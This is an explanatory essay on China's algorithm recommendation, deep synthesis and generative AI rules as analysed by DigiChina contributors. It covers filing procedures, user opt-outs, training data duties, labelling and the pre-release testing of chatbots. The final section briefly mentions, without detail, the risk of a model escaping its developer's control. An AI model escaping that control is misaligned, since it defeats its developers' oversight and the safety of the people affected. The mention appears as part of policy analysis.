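# DigiChina's analysts on how China's algorithm and generative AI rules work in practice

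## DigiChina and the three sets of rules it follows

Between 2021 and 2023 the Chinese government wrote three sets of rules for the algorithms behind online services. They cover, in order, the systems that choose what users see, media that software has generated or altered, and generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content and data, led the work on all three. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has translated several of the official Chinese texts into English and published comments on them by specialists in Chinese law and technology policy.

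### The project and its method

DigiChina began informally. Its editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, recalled in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to outsiders. New America, a Washington think tank, took the group in, and DigiChina published its first work in July 2017. That year it also produced the first complete English translation of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a national strategy running to 2030. Twelve scholars from 10 organisations had contributed to DigiChina by the time a research fund of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gave it $250,000. When Webster gave the Stanford interview, shortly before the 2020 US election, it had more than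 40 contributors. Stanford now houses the project, and DigiChina names the Ford Foundation as its major funder.

Webster covered Chinese technology as a journalist in Beijing, then spent five years at Yale Law School, where he ran unofficial dialogues between the United States and China. Rogier Creemers, a co-founder, teaches at Leiden University in the Netherlands and holds a doctorate in law. He signed his 2021 and 2023 comments as DigiChina's senior editor, though its *People* page now lists only Webster and an editor-at-large, Johanna Costigan.

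For a new rule, contributors usually translate the Chinese text first, check their version against other translations, and print the original underneath. Invited specialists then comment on the rule under their own names, in a format the project came to call a DigiChina Forum. DigiChina works quickly. When the CAC released its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021, DigiChina published a translation and *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), with comments by three specialists, on the same day. The generative AI draft came out on 11 April 2023, and *How Will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023) followed on 19 April, three weeks before the public comment period closed.

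Ten people signed contributions to that forum, and they disagreed. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected the draft's training data requirements to make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble large enough datasets. Zac Haluza, an associate editor of the project, thought products built within the new limits could help China's weak market for online business software. DigiChina published both views without endorsing either, so forecasts in its forums are the contributors' own.

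Work that contributors publish elsewhere also needs to be kept separate from DigiChina's. Matt Sheehan, who wrote for the 2023 forum, works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Carnegie Endowment (2024) is one paper in his three-part series on these same CAC rules. The series, which Carnegie published, is a fuller account than his forum comment.

DigiChina spends less time on translation than it once did. Webster told Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that the project originally "did a lot of just translating the raw policy documents," but that translation had lately become "a little less important." He gave no reason. DigiChina's recent publications fit his description. They include a long essay on cross-border data transfers, a glossary of Chinese terms for AI agents, a forum on a speech by Xi Jinping, and a December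 2025 study of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Because of this shift, DigiChina has translated more of the early documents on the three sets of rules than the later ones.

### What the rules cover

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the recommendation provisions) came first. Article 2, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Translation*, lists five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches, and dispatch work or make decisions. The provisions therefore cover both short-video apps and food-delivery platforms that assign orders to drivers.

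Toner wrote that China was "breaking new regulatory ground" with the draft, which set rules specifically for recommender systems. Creemers saw the draft as an extension of content control. He argued that Chinese regulators, who had long removed some information and promoted other information, were now also regulating the order and prominence in which platforms present it. Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, put more weight on the economy. Large platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent had spread into one business after another with little regulation, and he thought their competitive practices had produced a backlash partly aimed at protecting consumers. Both readings fit the text, which tells providers to promote "mainstream value orientations" and forbids them to use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices.

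The second set concerns "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce or edit text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws, list face swapping, voice imitation, music generation and question-and-answer dialogue among the technologies covered, so the provisions covered chatbots before the third set of rules existed.

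The third set, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, applies to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

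The draft rules for chatbots came three months after the deep synthesis provisions took effect, and Sheehan noted in the 2023 forum that they covered almost exactly the same applications. He explained that the CAC had designed the deep synthesis provisions around deepfakes, meaning faked images and recordings of real people, and had included text without expecting tens of millions of people to use chatbots, as they did once ChatGPT appeared. Sheehan called the Chinese approach "vertical", with a separate regulation for each application, and contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which covers most uses of AI in a single law. Vertical rules can be precise, but regulators have to keep writing more of them. Regulators can also reuse parts of earlier rules. The Interim Measures take their labelling duty from the deep synthesis provisions and their filing procedure from the recommendation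 provisions, so the company behind a public chatbot has to read all three.

| Rules | Draft released | Final text dated | In force | Issuing bodies | Translated by DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Public Security, State Administration for Market Regulation | Draft and final |
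| Deep synthesis provisions | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Public Security | Draft |
| Interim Measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six others, including the ministries of education, science and public security | Draft |

### Their legal rank

All three are departmental rules. Lexis China's *Regulations on the Record-filing Review of Regulations and Rules* define these as rules that ministries, commissions and certain other agencies of the State Council, China's cabinet, make on the basis of higher legislation. They rank below, in ascending order, the State Council's administrative regulations, the laws that the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass, and the constitution. Departmental rules are binding, but because of their low rank, they give way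 where a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise, and agencies can write only limited fines into them.

The legislation underneath matters accordingly. Webster speaks of "the three laws": the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021. Together they set duties for those who run networks or handle data, and the opening article of each of the three sets of rules names all of them as its legal basis. (The recommendation and deep synthesis provisions also cite the State Council's regulation on internet information services, and the Interim Measures cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.)

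Some duties in the AI rules were therefore already in law. The Interim Measures require providers that train models on personal information to have the person's consent or another legal basis. Caroline Meinhardt, a former student editor at DigiChina, described such clauses in the 2023 draft as reminders that the Personal Information Protection Law also applies to generative AI. Creemers likewise pointed out that this law itself bans unreasonable algorithmic pricing, a ban the recommendation provisions repeat. Regulators can act against either violation under a full law as well as a departmental rule.

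### Drafts and final texts

DigiChina translated all three drafts but, it seems, only one of the final texts. For the recommendation provisions, Creemers revised the August 2021 translation to match the final version, and Webster added a summary of the changes. *Translation* (Creemers, 2022), DigiChina's English text of the deep synthesis rules, still follows the January draft. An editor's note above it refers readers to China Law Translate, a separate site, for the version in force.

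Huang, Toner and two colleagues (2023) translated the generative AI draft in *Translation*, which links to the forum but not to a final text. DigiChina's newsletter archive includes an announcement of that translation in April 2023 but has no such entry for the Interim Measures that July. The English version of the Measures in AGORA's database comes from China Law Translate.

Anyone who relies on DigiChina's translation of the draft deep synthesis rules can get details wrong that matter to a provider. The draft listed services ranging from voice imitation to virtual scenes and required a prominent label on the output of all of them. The final text keeps a similar list but requires the label only for services that might confuse or mislead the public. It also adds an article that forbids anyone to remove or hide the labels.

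The recommendation provisions allow a closer comparison, because DigiChina has both versions in English. Webster picked out five changes.

In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the draft, Article 3 made the CAC and its local offices alone responsible for supervision and enforcement. The final article gives the CAC "overall coordination" and makes the telecommunications, police and market regulators responsible within their own fields. Platforms therefore answer to four authorities, and how strictly these authorities apply the provisions depends partly on how well they work together.

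A new Article 13 bans invented news. Webster headed this change "No algorithmic fake news" and traced it to a similar clause in China's 2019 rules on online audio and video. The article also requires a permit for news services and forbids platforms to distribute news, even if accurate, from any organisation outside a range that the state determines.

The CAC also removed the draft Article 10's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that a system attaches to people to decide what to show them. The final Article 10 still forbids tags based on unlawful or harmful keywords. The remaining protection against discrimination is the ban on unreasonable differences in prices and other trading conditions. That protects people as shoppers, but it would not obviously help someone whose news a platform chose based on their ethnicity or sex.

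Article 19, added for older users, requires providers to take account of what these users need when they travel, see a doctor, shop or handle official business, and to watch for fraud against them.

The last change Webster lists is a ban on monopolistic behaviour in the new Article 15, which he thought likely reflected the arrival of the market regulator. It was less new than the other additions, because the draft had already prohibited "self-preferencing" and improper competition in an article mostly about fake accounts and manipulated rankings. The final text gives competition a separate article and extends it to unreasonable restrictions on other providers, but drops the word "self-preferencing". In the 2023 forum, Seaton Huang, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, cited the recommendation provisions as a precedent for stopping firms from favouring their own products. Only the draft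 had explicitly prohibited this, although a regulator could perhaps act against the same conduct under the broader wording of Article 15.

Webster's list omits a change to Article 12. The draft required providers to make their ranking and recommendation rules more transparent and easier to understand, but the final version only encourages them to.

Changes of this size are a reason to treat DigiChina's commentary with some caution. Its contributors wrote mostly about drafts, within days of their release, so their remarks on how a rule would work are forecasts about a text that the CAC could still rewrite. In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, Vincent Brussee of Leiden University compared CAC drafts with the final documents and concluded that consultation on the generative AI rules had led to "a drastic regulatory U-turn" that scholars had not expected. A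 prediction from April 2023 may have failed because its author misjudged the regulator, or because the clause it concerned never came into force.

In August 2021, Creemers observed that the draft recommendation provisions covered only "Internet information services", which include social media, shopping and ride-hailing, and were not meant to govern how government bodies use algorithms. He saw the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law, which gave people stronger rights as consumers and employees but no strong, enforceable rights as citizens against the state. His point still holds because the CAC left the scope in Article 2 almost unchanged in the final text. Under the final provisions, a user can complain to the platform about its algorithm or report the platform to the regulator, but neither route is designed for complaints about an algorithm that the regulator, or any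 other part of the government, runs.

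## Filing an algorithm and giving users control over it

The recommendation provisions require platforms to report certain algorithms to the CAC and to give users some control over what those algorithms show them. The reporting requirement, called algorithm filing, applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could sway the public or help people organise. The provisions don't define either phrase. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* and report that in practice every AI service open to the public has to file.

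### The filing procedure

Under Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina, 2022), a provider must file through an online system within 10 working days of starting its service. The provider reports its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. It must report any later change within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days if it closes the service.

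The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to answer. If the materials are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the filing; otherwise, it refuses and explains why. The provider must display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

Under these articles, officials check whether the file is complete, and the service may already be running when they do. Pi and colleagues nevertheless call the system "pre-market approval" and write that a service without a number is illegal. That description fits large generative models better, because they go through a separate review with testing. The same paper lists the review for ordinary algorithm filings as an online "procedural check". Still, some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app, so a company may need one before launch regardless of Article 24.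 Some companies also have a financial reason to file, because Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

Providers that have to file must also conduct a security assessment, for which Article 27 only refers to other state regulations. Under Article 28, the CAC and the other authorities also carry out their own assessments of algorithms, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. The provider must keep network records and supply technical and data support. Regulators can therefore look beyond a company's own account of its algorithm, but only by opening an assessment.

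Article 23 also requires the authorities to manage providers by grade and category, using criteria that include political influence, number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. In DigiChina's 2021 forum, Creemers read the draft as an attempt to "pierce the corporate veil" and regulate algorithms by their use and impact. He compared it with the Multi-Level Protection System. Under that system, operators of Chinese networks rank their systems by the harm a failure would cause, and higher levels carry stricter security duties. The Data Security Law treats data in a similar way.

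So far, the sorting of algorithms by category is easier to see than the sorting by grade. Pi and colleagues found seven self-assessment templates for different types of algorithm. Providers of personalised recommendations have to cover safeguards for diverse content, and companies that dispatch delivery riders have to cover how they evaluate the algorithm's decisions. The public entries state a category but no grade, so the only division by political influence that outsiders can see is between providers that have to file and those that don't.

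### What the registry contains

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that most were one page long, with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, gave the formula for its "hot search" list of trending topics as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Someone could more or less have guessed this without knowing anything about the algorithm.

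Sheehan and Du then read the CAC's user manual for companies, and its screenshots showed a much longer form. Providers have to name every dataset they used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload a security self-assessment, which the public cannot see. Sheehan and Du concluded that filing apparently did not give the government access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it did.

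In 2022, DigiChina's analysts could not tell whether the self-assessments were cursory or comprehensive. The templates Pi and colleagues examined suggest the CAC at least asks for a lot of information, including how the provider reduces risks and protects users' rights.

| Information | Filed with the CAC | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product, type of algorithm, purpose | Yes | Yes |
| How the algorithm works | In detail | Short summary |
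| Training datasets and their sources | Yes | No |
| Use of biometric or other personal information | Yes | No |
| Security self-assessment | Yes | No |
| Monthly active users, personalisation controls, youth protection | Yes | No |

By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. About 87% concerned generative AI, and the remaining 740 or so concerned the recommendation, ranking, search, filtering and dispatch algorithms that most of the 2022 provisions are about. About 76% of the organisations had filed a single algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33 and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, 23. The CAC publishes the entries in batches of Word documents, with no searchable database, so anyone who wants these totals has to compile them by hand.

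A long form helps regulators only if they can judge the answers. Sheehan and Du cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language with CAC officials. More than three years later, Pi and colleagues still could not observe how officials verify technical submissions, or whether they have the capacity to verify them. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was useful, because the CAC could learn from it what information it lacked and use it as a basis for asking companies for more. That forecast has held up well, since the CAC later extended the same system to deep synthesis and generative AI.

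### Douyin and the limits of user control

Under Articles 16 and 17, a platform must tell users clearly about its recommendation service and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. It must offer users either an option that does not target their individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. It must also let them choose or delete the tags used to target them. Where an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the platform must give them an explanation.

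In August 2021 Toner considered how the draft duties would apply to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Douyin plays one short video after another, selected to keep the viewer in the app.

Toner pointed out that tags, which are explicit labels such as "football fan", are only a small part of what Douyin uses to choose videos. The videos people watch, how long they watch them, the accounts they follow and the links they click matter at least as much. Someone who deletes a football tag but keeps watching football clips will probably keep getting them. Douyin would also struggle to display all this behaviour concisely. TikTok already let users download their data, which came as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times.

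Douyin's own description of its algorithm has since supported her. According to Pandaily, a news site covering Chinese technology, Douyin said in 2025 that the algorithm barely relies on manual tags for videos or users and instead uses deep neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. Feng, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, wrote that Douyin described the process as finding correlations between what users do and the features of the content. A right to delete tags gives people little control over such a system.

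Toner expected the right to an explanation to be hard to enforce, because researchers often could not say why a complex model had produced a particular result. Europeans had already argued for years about a similar right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

Douyin has become more open about how its system works in general. It launched a website on the subject on 30 March 2025 (TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*, 2025), three years after Article 16 took effect. It later added an animated demonstration. According to Huanqiu's news report *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示*, visitors can watch the system score the match between an imaginary user and a video, move a clock to see how recommendations change with the time of day, and drag a slider that adds random variety. The site had more than 2 million visits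 in under a year, though Douyin has over 600 million daily users.

The demonstration fits Article 16, which requires disclosure of the main mechanisms, but it does not show a real user why a particular video appeared on their phone. Article 17 might not require that explanation either, since one video recommendation would hardly count as a "major influence" on someone's rights. A rider whose pay depends on a dispatch algorithm would have a stronger claim to an explanation.

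Some platforms seem to have been slow to publish even the general principles of their algorithms. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered major platforms to disclose their algorithms' basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms. Article 16 had required them to disclose nearly the same information since March 2022.

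Toner also asked how an app built to hold attention could comply with Article 8, which bans algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. The final text sets no limit on viewing time and names no forbidden design feature, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether Douyin complies. Article 18 separately bans leading minors into online addiction. Interviewed for *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms* (Schoenmakers, 2021), Creemers put more weight on spending. He said the government wanted people to consume more but worried that they would buy things with money they did not have, partly because the large platforms also arranged loans. If he was right, a shopping app that encourages people to borrow is a more natural target than a video feed, but the wording covers both.

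### Switching the feed off

Toner thought Douyin users would most likely only be able to turn personalisation off entirely. She found it hard to imagine many people doing so, because the recommendations are central to enjoying the app.

Creemers said in his interview with Schoenmakers that people should be able to switch off an algorithm unless the service needs it to function, and that the company cannot deny the service to those who do. Article 17 gives users a weaker right. It requires the platform to stop the recommendation service immediately, but sets no standard for the service that remains.

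On 2 March 2022, the day after the provisions took effect, the Chinese news site Guancha published IT professional Xiong Jie's test of the new switches for turning off recommendations. A translation project at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published the English version as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong found that the main apps had added switches but hidden them so well that even he needed some time to find them. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer platform, the switch worked, but his feed then showed no more than three new items a day and kept repeating old answers. The platform's own list of popular questions, its busiest content, never appeared in the feed.

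Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the unpersonalised feed worse so that users would turn personalisation back on. One person's rough count cannot establish that, but it shows how a platform could provide the switch and still discourage people from using it. Xiong suggested that regulators consider requiring platforms to get a user's express permission before personalising anything.

Douyin users can now turn off personalised recommendations with one click, according to *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025), the registration of a trial at Peking University. The researchers planned to recruit 1,200 Douyin users and tell 800 of them that turning off personalisation could reduce overuse and broaden the information they see. Participants would upload screenshots so the researchers could check their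 settings. The registration was written before the trial began and has no results. There appears to be no public figure for how many Douyin users have turned personalisation off.

In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers gave Douyin users an incentive to either turn personalisation off or stop using the app for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had turned personalisation off used Douyin less than a control group, reported working or studying more efficiently, and had a more negative view of the app. Those who had stopped using Douyin showed no significant change in use after the four weeks.

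Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) studied TikTok rather than Douyin in *For you vs. for everyone*. Without personalised feeds, their participants used the app less often and for less time, regulated their use better and enjoyed it less. The off-switch may therefore do more to reduce compulsive use than Article 8's general ban. But Toner doubted that many people would switch off personalisation, because they would enjoy the app less, and the Douyin participants had an incentive that ordinary users lack.

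### Filing and changes to the algorithm

A filing number proves only that a provider reported its algorithm and that officials accepted the documents as complete. Article 25 does not require a provider to change anything to get a number, so a platform with a valid one could still have an off-switch that leaves users with an almost empty feed.

The recent changes the CAC has publicised came from enforcement campaigns. One ran from 24 November 2024 to 14 February 2025, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and Douyin announced ten transparency measures during it. Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* that by May 2025 Douyin had also added a tool for reviewing recently viewed content and adjusting preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app, had introduced a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. A CAC official said that problems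 remained with how the features were used and with the quality of recommendations. Douyin's owner, ByteDance, had been in the registry since the first batch of filings, more than two years before this campaign began.

A 2026 campaign covered delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms. According to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), major companies made 63 changes, and several promised not to assign orders based on a worker's age or gender. The CAC acknowledged that some platforms had fixed only selected problems, or were reluctant to act until their competitors did.

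## Releasing a generative AI service under the rules

Before releasing a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company has to prepare its training data, accept responsibility for the chatbot's output, label that output and go through an assessment. The April 2023 draft was strict on all four, and contributors to DigiChina's forum that month doubted that companies could meet several of its demands. The CAC softened some of these clauses in the final Interim Measures and kept others.

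### Who has to comply

The draft applied to services for "the public". Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, could not tell whether this meant only consumers, which would leave out services sold to businesses. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, listed other unclear cases, such as a service licensed to one company for internal use or an open model that anyone can download and install.

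The final text doesn't define "the public" either. Officials seem to read the term broadly. In 2024 Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The resulting article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, mentions anecdotal evidence that the rules may apply to some products meant only for business customers.

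Toner asked how the draft applied to research, since Article 2 covered the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products but every later article addressed providers. Sun and Zeng blamed a misleading English translation. They read the Chinese text as covering research and development only where a public service was involved. The final text settled the matter by exempting work that is not offered to the public, but ethics review measures in force since March 2026 now apply to research. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, these measures require universities, research institutions and companies doing AI research to set up ethics committees. Models able to mobilise public opinion also need a review by outside experts.

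### Training data

Article 7 of the draft required providers to "ensure" that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The deep synthesis provisions had only required them to keep training data secure and follow the rules on personal information. Toner found the draft's requirement striking because developers scrape much of their data from the web in bulk. She thought it could conceivably push Chinese teams to build better filters, but was more likely to leave them short of data and behind foreign competitors.

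The final Article 7 tells providers to take "effective measures" to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. This is much easier to comply with, because a company can show that it filtered its data but could hardly show that everything it had scraped was true. The CAC did not relax the copyright clause in the same way, so providers still must not infringe other people's intellectual property. As Toner pointed out, though, the copyright status of much scraped material is unclear.

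Toner's forecast about datasets has not come true. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese open-weight models performed near the state of the art. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best open model from an American lab. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading Chinese open models are still roughly six months behind the leading American ones. But the constraint that Meinhardt and colleagues describe is a shortage of computing power, caused by US export controls on advanced chips. Toner was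 also predicting the effect of a clause that the CAC later weakened, so her forecast was never properly tested.

The draft required providers to respond when people asked them to revise, mask or remove personal information. In the 2023 forum, Meinhardt doubted that companies could commit to making such changes in their training data. Deleting a record from a dataset does not remove what a trained model has learned from it. Article 11 of the final text still requires providers to handle deletion requests promptly, but the rest of that article concerns what users type and their usage records. The Measures don't specify whether a company must also clean its training set or retrain the model.

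Meinhardt also read the draft as requiring providers to tell users where their training data came from. Under the final Article 19, providers must explain this to regulators who inspect them.

### Responsibility for what the chatbot writes

Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in way to check whether a statement is true. The draft also did not define truth. Chen could not tell whether an incomplete answer, which can mislead as badly as a false one, would violate the rule.

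Sheehan thought this clause showed why the CAC wanted a new rule so soon after the deep synthesis provisions. Requiring truthful output makes sense for a chatbot but not for the generated images that the earlier provisions mainly targeted. The final Article 4 calls for effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. It still bans "fake and harmful information", so the CAC has not excused false answers altogether. The CAC dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it repeating prohibited content. Providers must now act "promptly" and report the content to the authorities.

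Toner's second doubt concerned companies that let others build on their models through an API, a connection that allows one program to use another. The draft made them responsible for all the content produced. She found this "appealingly simple" but expected practical problems, because the developer would answer for choices that its business customers made about the design of an app or the limits on its users. (She disclosed that she sat on the board of OpenAI, which sells such access.)

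The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) kept the principle. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content, and Article 22 counts a company that offers its model through an API as a provider. The API customer now has duties too. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, requires apps that call another company's filed model to register with the local office and display the model's name and either its filing number or their own registration number. The notice does not specify how the two companies share responsibility for a bad answer.

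Courts have so far not held providers liable for everything their services generate. In China's first case about an AI "hallucination" (a false statement that a model presents as fact), the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service rather than a product and held that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. According to Legal 500, the court expected providers to take reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy, correct errors and tell users about the system's limits. In another case, a court rejected hallucination as a defence to defamation by an AI search function.

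*AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court issued 24-article guidance on AI liability on 7 September 2026. The guidance also takes a fault-based approach to generative software, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. These decisions concern claims for damages, and a regulator can enforce Article 9 without waiting for a court to find fault.

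Political content is a harder problem than factual errors. China's censors had spent more than two decades blocking websites, searches and forbidden terms, but Paul Triolo, by then at CSIS, argued that keywords would not work for chatbots. Users can phrase a question in many ways, and the model composes a new answer each time, so censors have no existing page to block. He expected regulators to make companies build political limits into the models through the choice of data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide further training. He warned that overly heavy limits would make the answers predictable and dull.

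Companies have ended up using both methods. The documents they file before release include a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and companies may have to fine-tune the model repeatedly until officials accept its answers. Webster told Hendrix in 2025 that the DeepSeek app and ByteDance's chatbot app, Doubao, avoid politically sensitive subjects in Chinese history, but that it was less clear how durably the underlying models were censored.

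### Labelling

The forum included little on labelling, although Luo and Dan listed it among the practical challenges. In AGORA's English text, Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions requires all generated or edited content to carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use. A conspicuous label is required only on output that might mislead the public, which can include text from dialogue services that imitate a person.

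A company therefore had to judge whether its chatbot's text might mislead anyone. More detailed labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They set requirements for visible labels on text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and for identifiers hidden in a file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden identifiers and notify users. The CAC's enforcement campaign in April 2026 still targeted labels, so some companies had evidently not complied.

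The deep synthesis provisions add several duties to those in the Interim Measures. A provider must verify users' real identities, for instance by phone number, before letting them publish information. It must review user inputs and system outputs, and maintain a database of features for recognising illegal content. If it discovers that someone has used the service to spread false information, it must refute the rumour and report it. Tools for editing faces or voices need a security assessment, and the provider must prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

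### Filing before release

Article 6 of the draft rules required every generative AI service to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm before release. According to Sun and Zeng, seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to services that could sway or organise the public. Article 17 of the final rules includes this limit, but it has made little difference to chatbots because, in practice, every public AI service has to file.

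Sheehan credited the speed of the 2023 draft partly to the CAC's existing filing system, which regulators could insert into each new rule. Officials soon added a second procedure for public generative AI services, according to the lawyers interviewed for ChinaTalk between April and June 2024. The Interim Measures do not mention this procedure. A company typically completes the ordinary algorithm filing first.

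| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | Before release |
| Documents | Online form and self-assessment | Self-assessment, user agreement, data annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions |
| Review | Mostly a formality | Documents and repeated tests of the model |
| Publication | Algorithm registry | Announcements by provincial offices and the CAC |

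The company gives the provincial CAC office accounts on the unreleased chatbot so that officials can test it. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations. No official document explains what the tests cover, but everyone interviewed agreed that prohibited content was the main concern.

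Two scholars disagreed about whether this was registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a professor at the University of Hong Kong, considered China's approach to AI lenient and designed to encourage growth. She cited lawyers who had observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan wrote for Carnegie that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

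The interviews support Sheehan's view. If officials can test a chatbot before release and keep it offline until its answers change, the company needs their permission, whatever the procedure is called. This licence is unusual, though, because no company formally fails; an unsuccessful one keeps revising its model. The CAC publishes only completed filings, so the number of services held back is unknown. Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing better.

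By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 apps and functions had used the simpler local registration, which is open to products that directly call a model already on file. A company with its own model still effectively needs a licence, assuming officials test as they did in 2024. That year, one lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering full review only for riskier models. The local route presumably relieves some of that pressure. Foreign companies use the system too. Apple Intelligence had completed filing for use on iPads and laptops, according to a November 2026 headline on the site that carries Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

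### Narrow services or general ones

Creemers expected the rules and China's industrial policy to steer chatbots away from the ChatGPT model and towards "more delineated, task-specific" services. Baidu had announced partnerships for its Ernie model with makers of cars and household goods, and the government's five-year plan favoured uses such as rural services and support for disabled people. People rarely ask a car or a household appliance for relationship advice or political opinions, he reasoned.

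He was right about the official emphasis. After visiting Shanghai in 2025, Webster said that discussions of AI in China focused more on manufacturing and power systems, and less on superintelligence, than American ones did. But industrial uses have not replaced general chatbots. DeepSeek and Doubao answer questions on almost any uncensored subject, and the open models that Meinhardt and colleagues compared compete on general reasoning as well as coding.

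Relationship advice turned out to be a poor example, because enough people formed attachments to chatbots that regulators wrote rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version bans virtual partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. The rules also support Sheehan's point about reuse, since a service that passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users has to submit a security assessment to the provincial CAC office.

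### Risks from more capable models

All these checks apply to services that reach the public, and the tests before release mainly cover content. They were not designed to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. Webster told Hendrix in August 2025 that China had robust rules for current uses of generative AI but was "a lot more hands off" about the risks of future systems.

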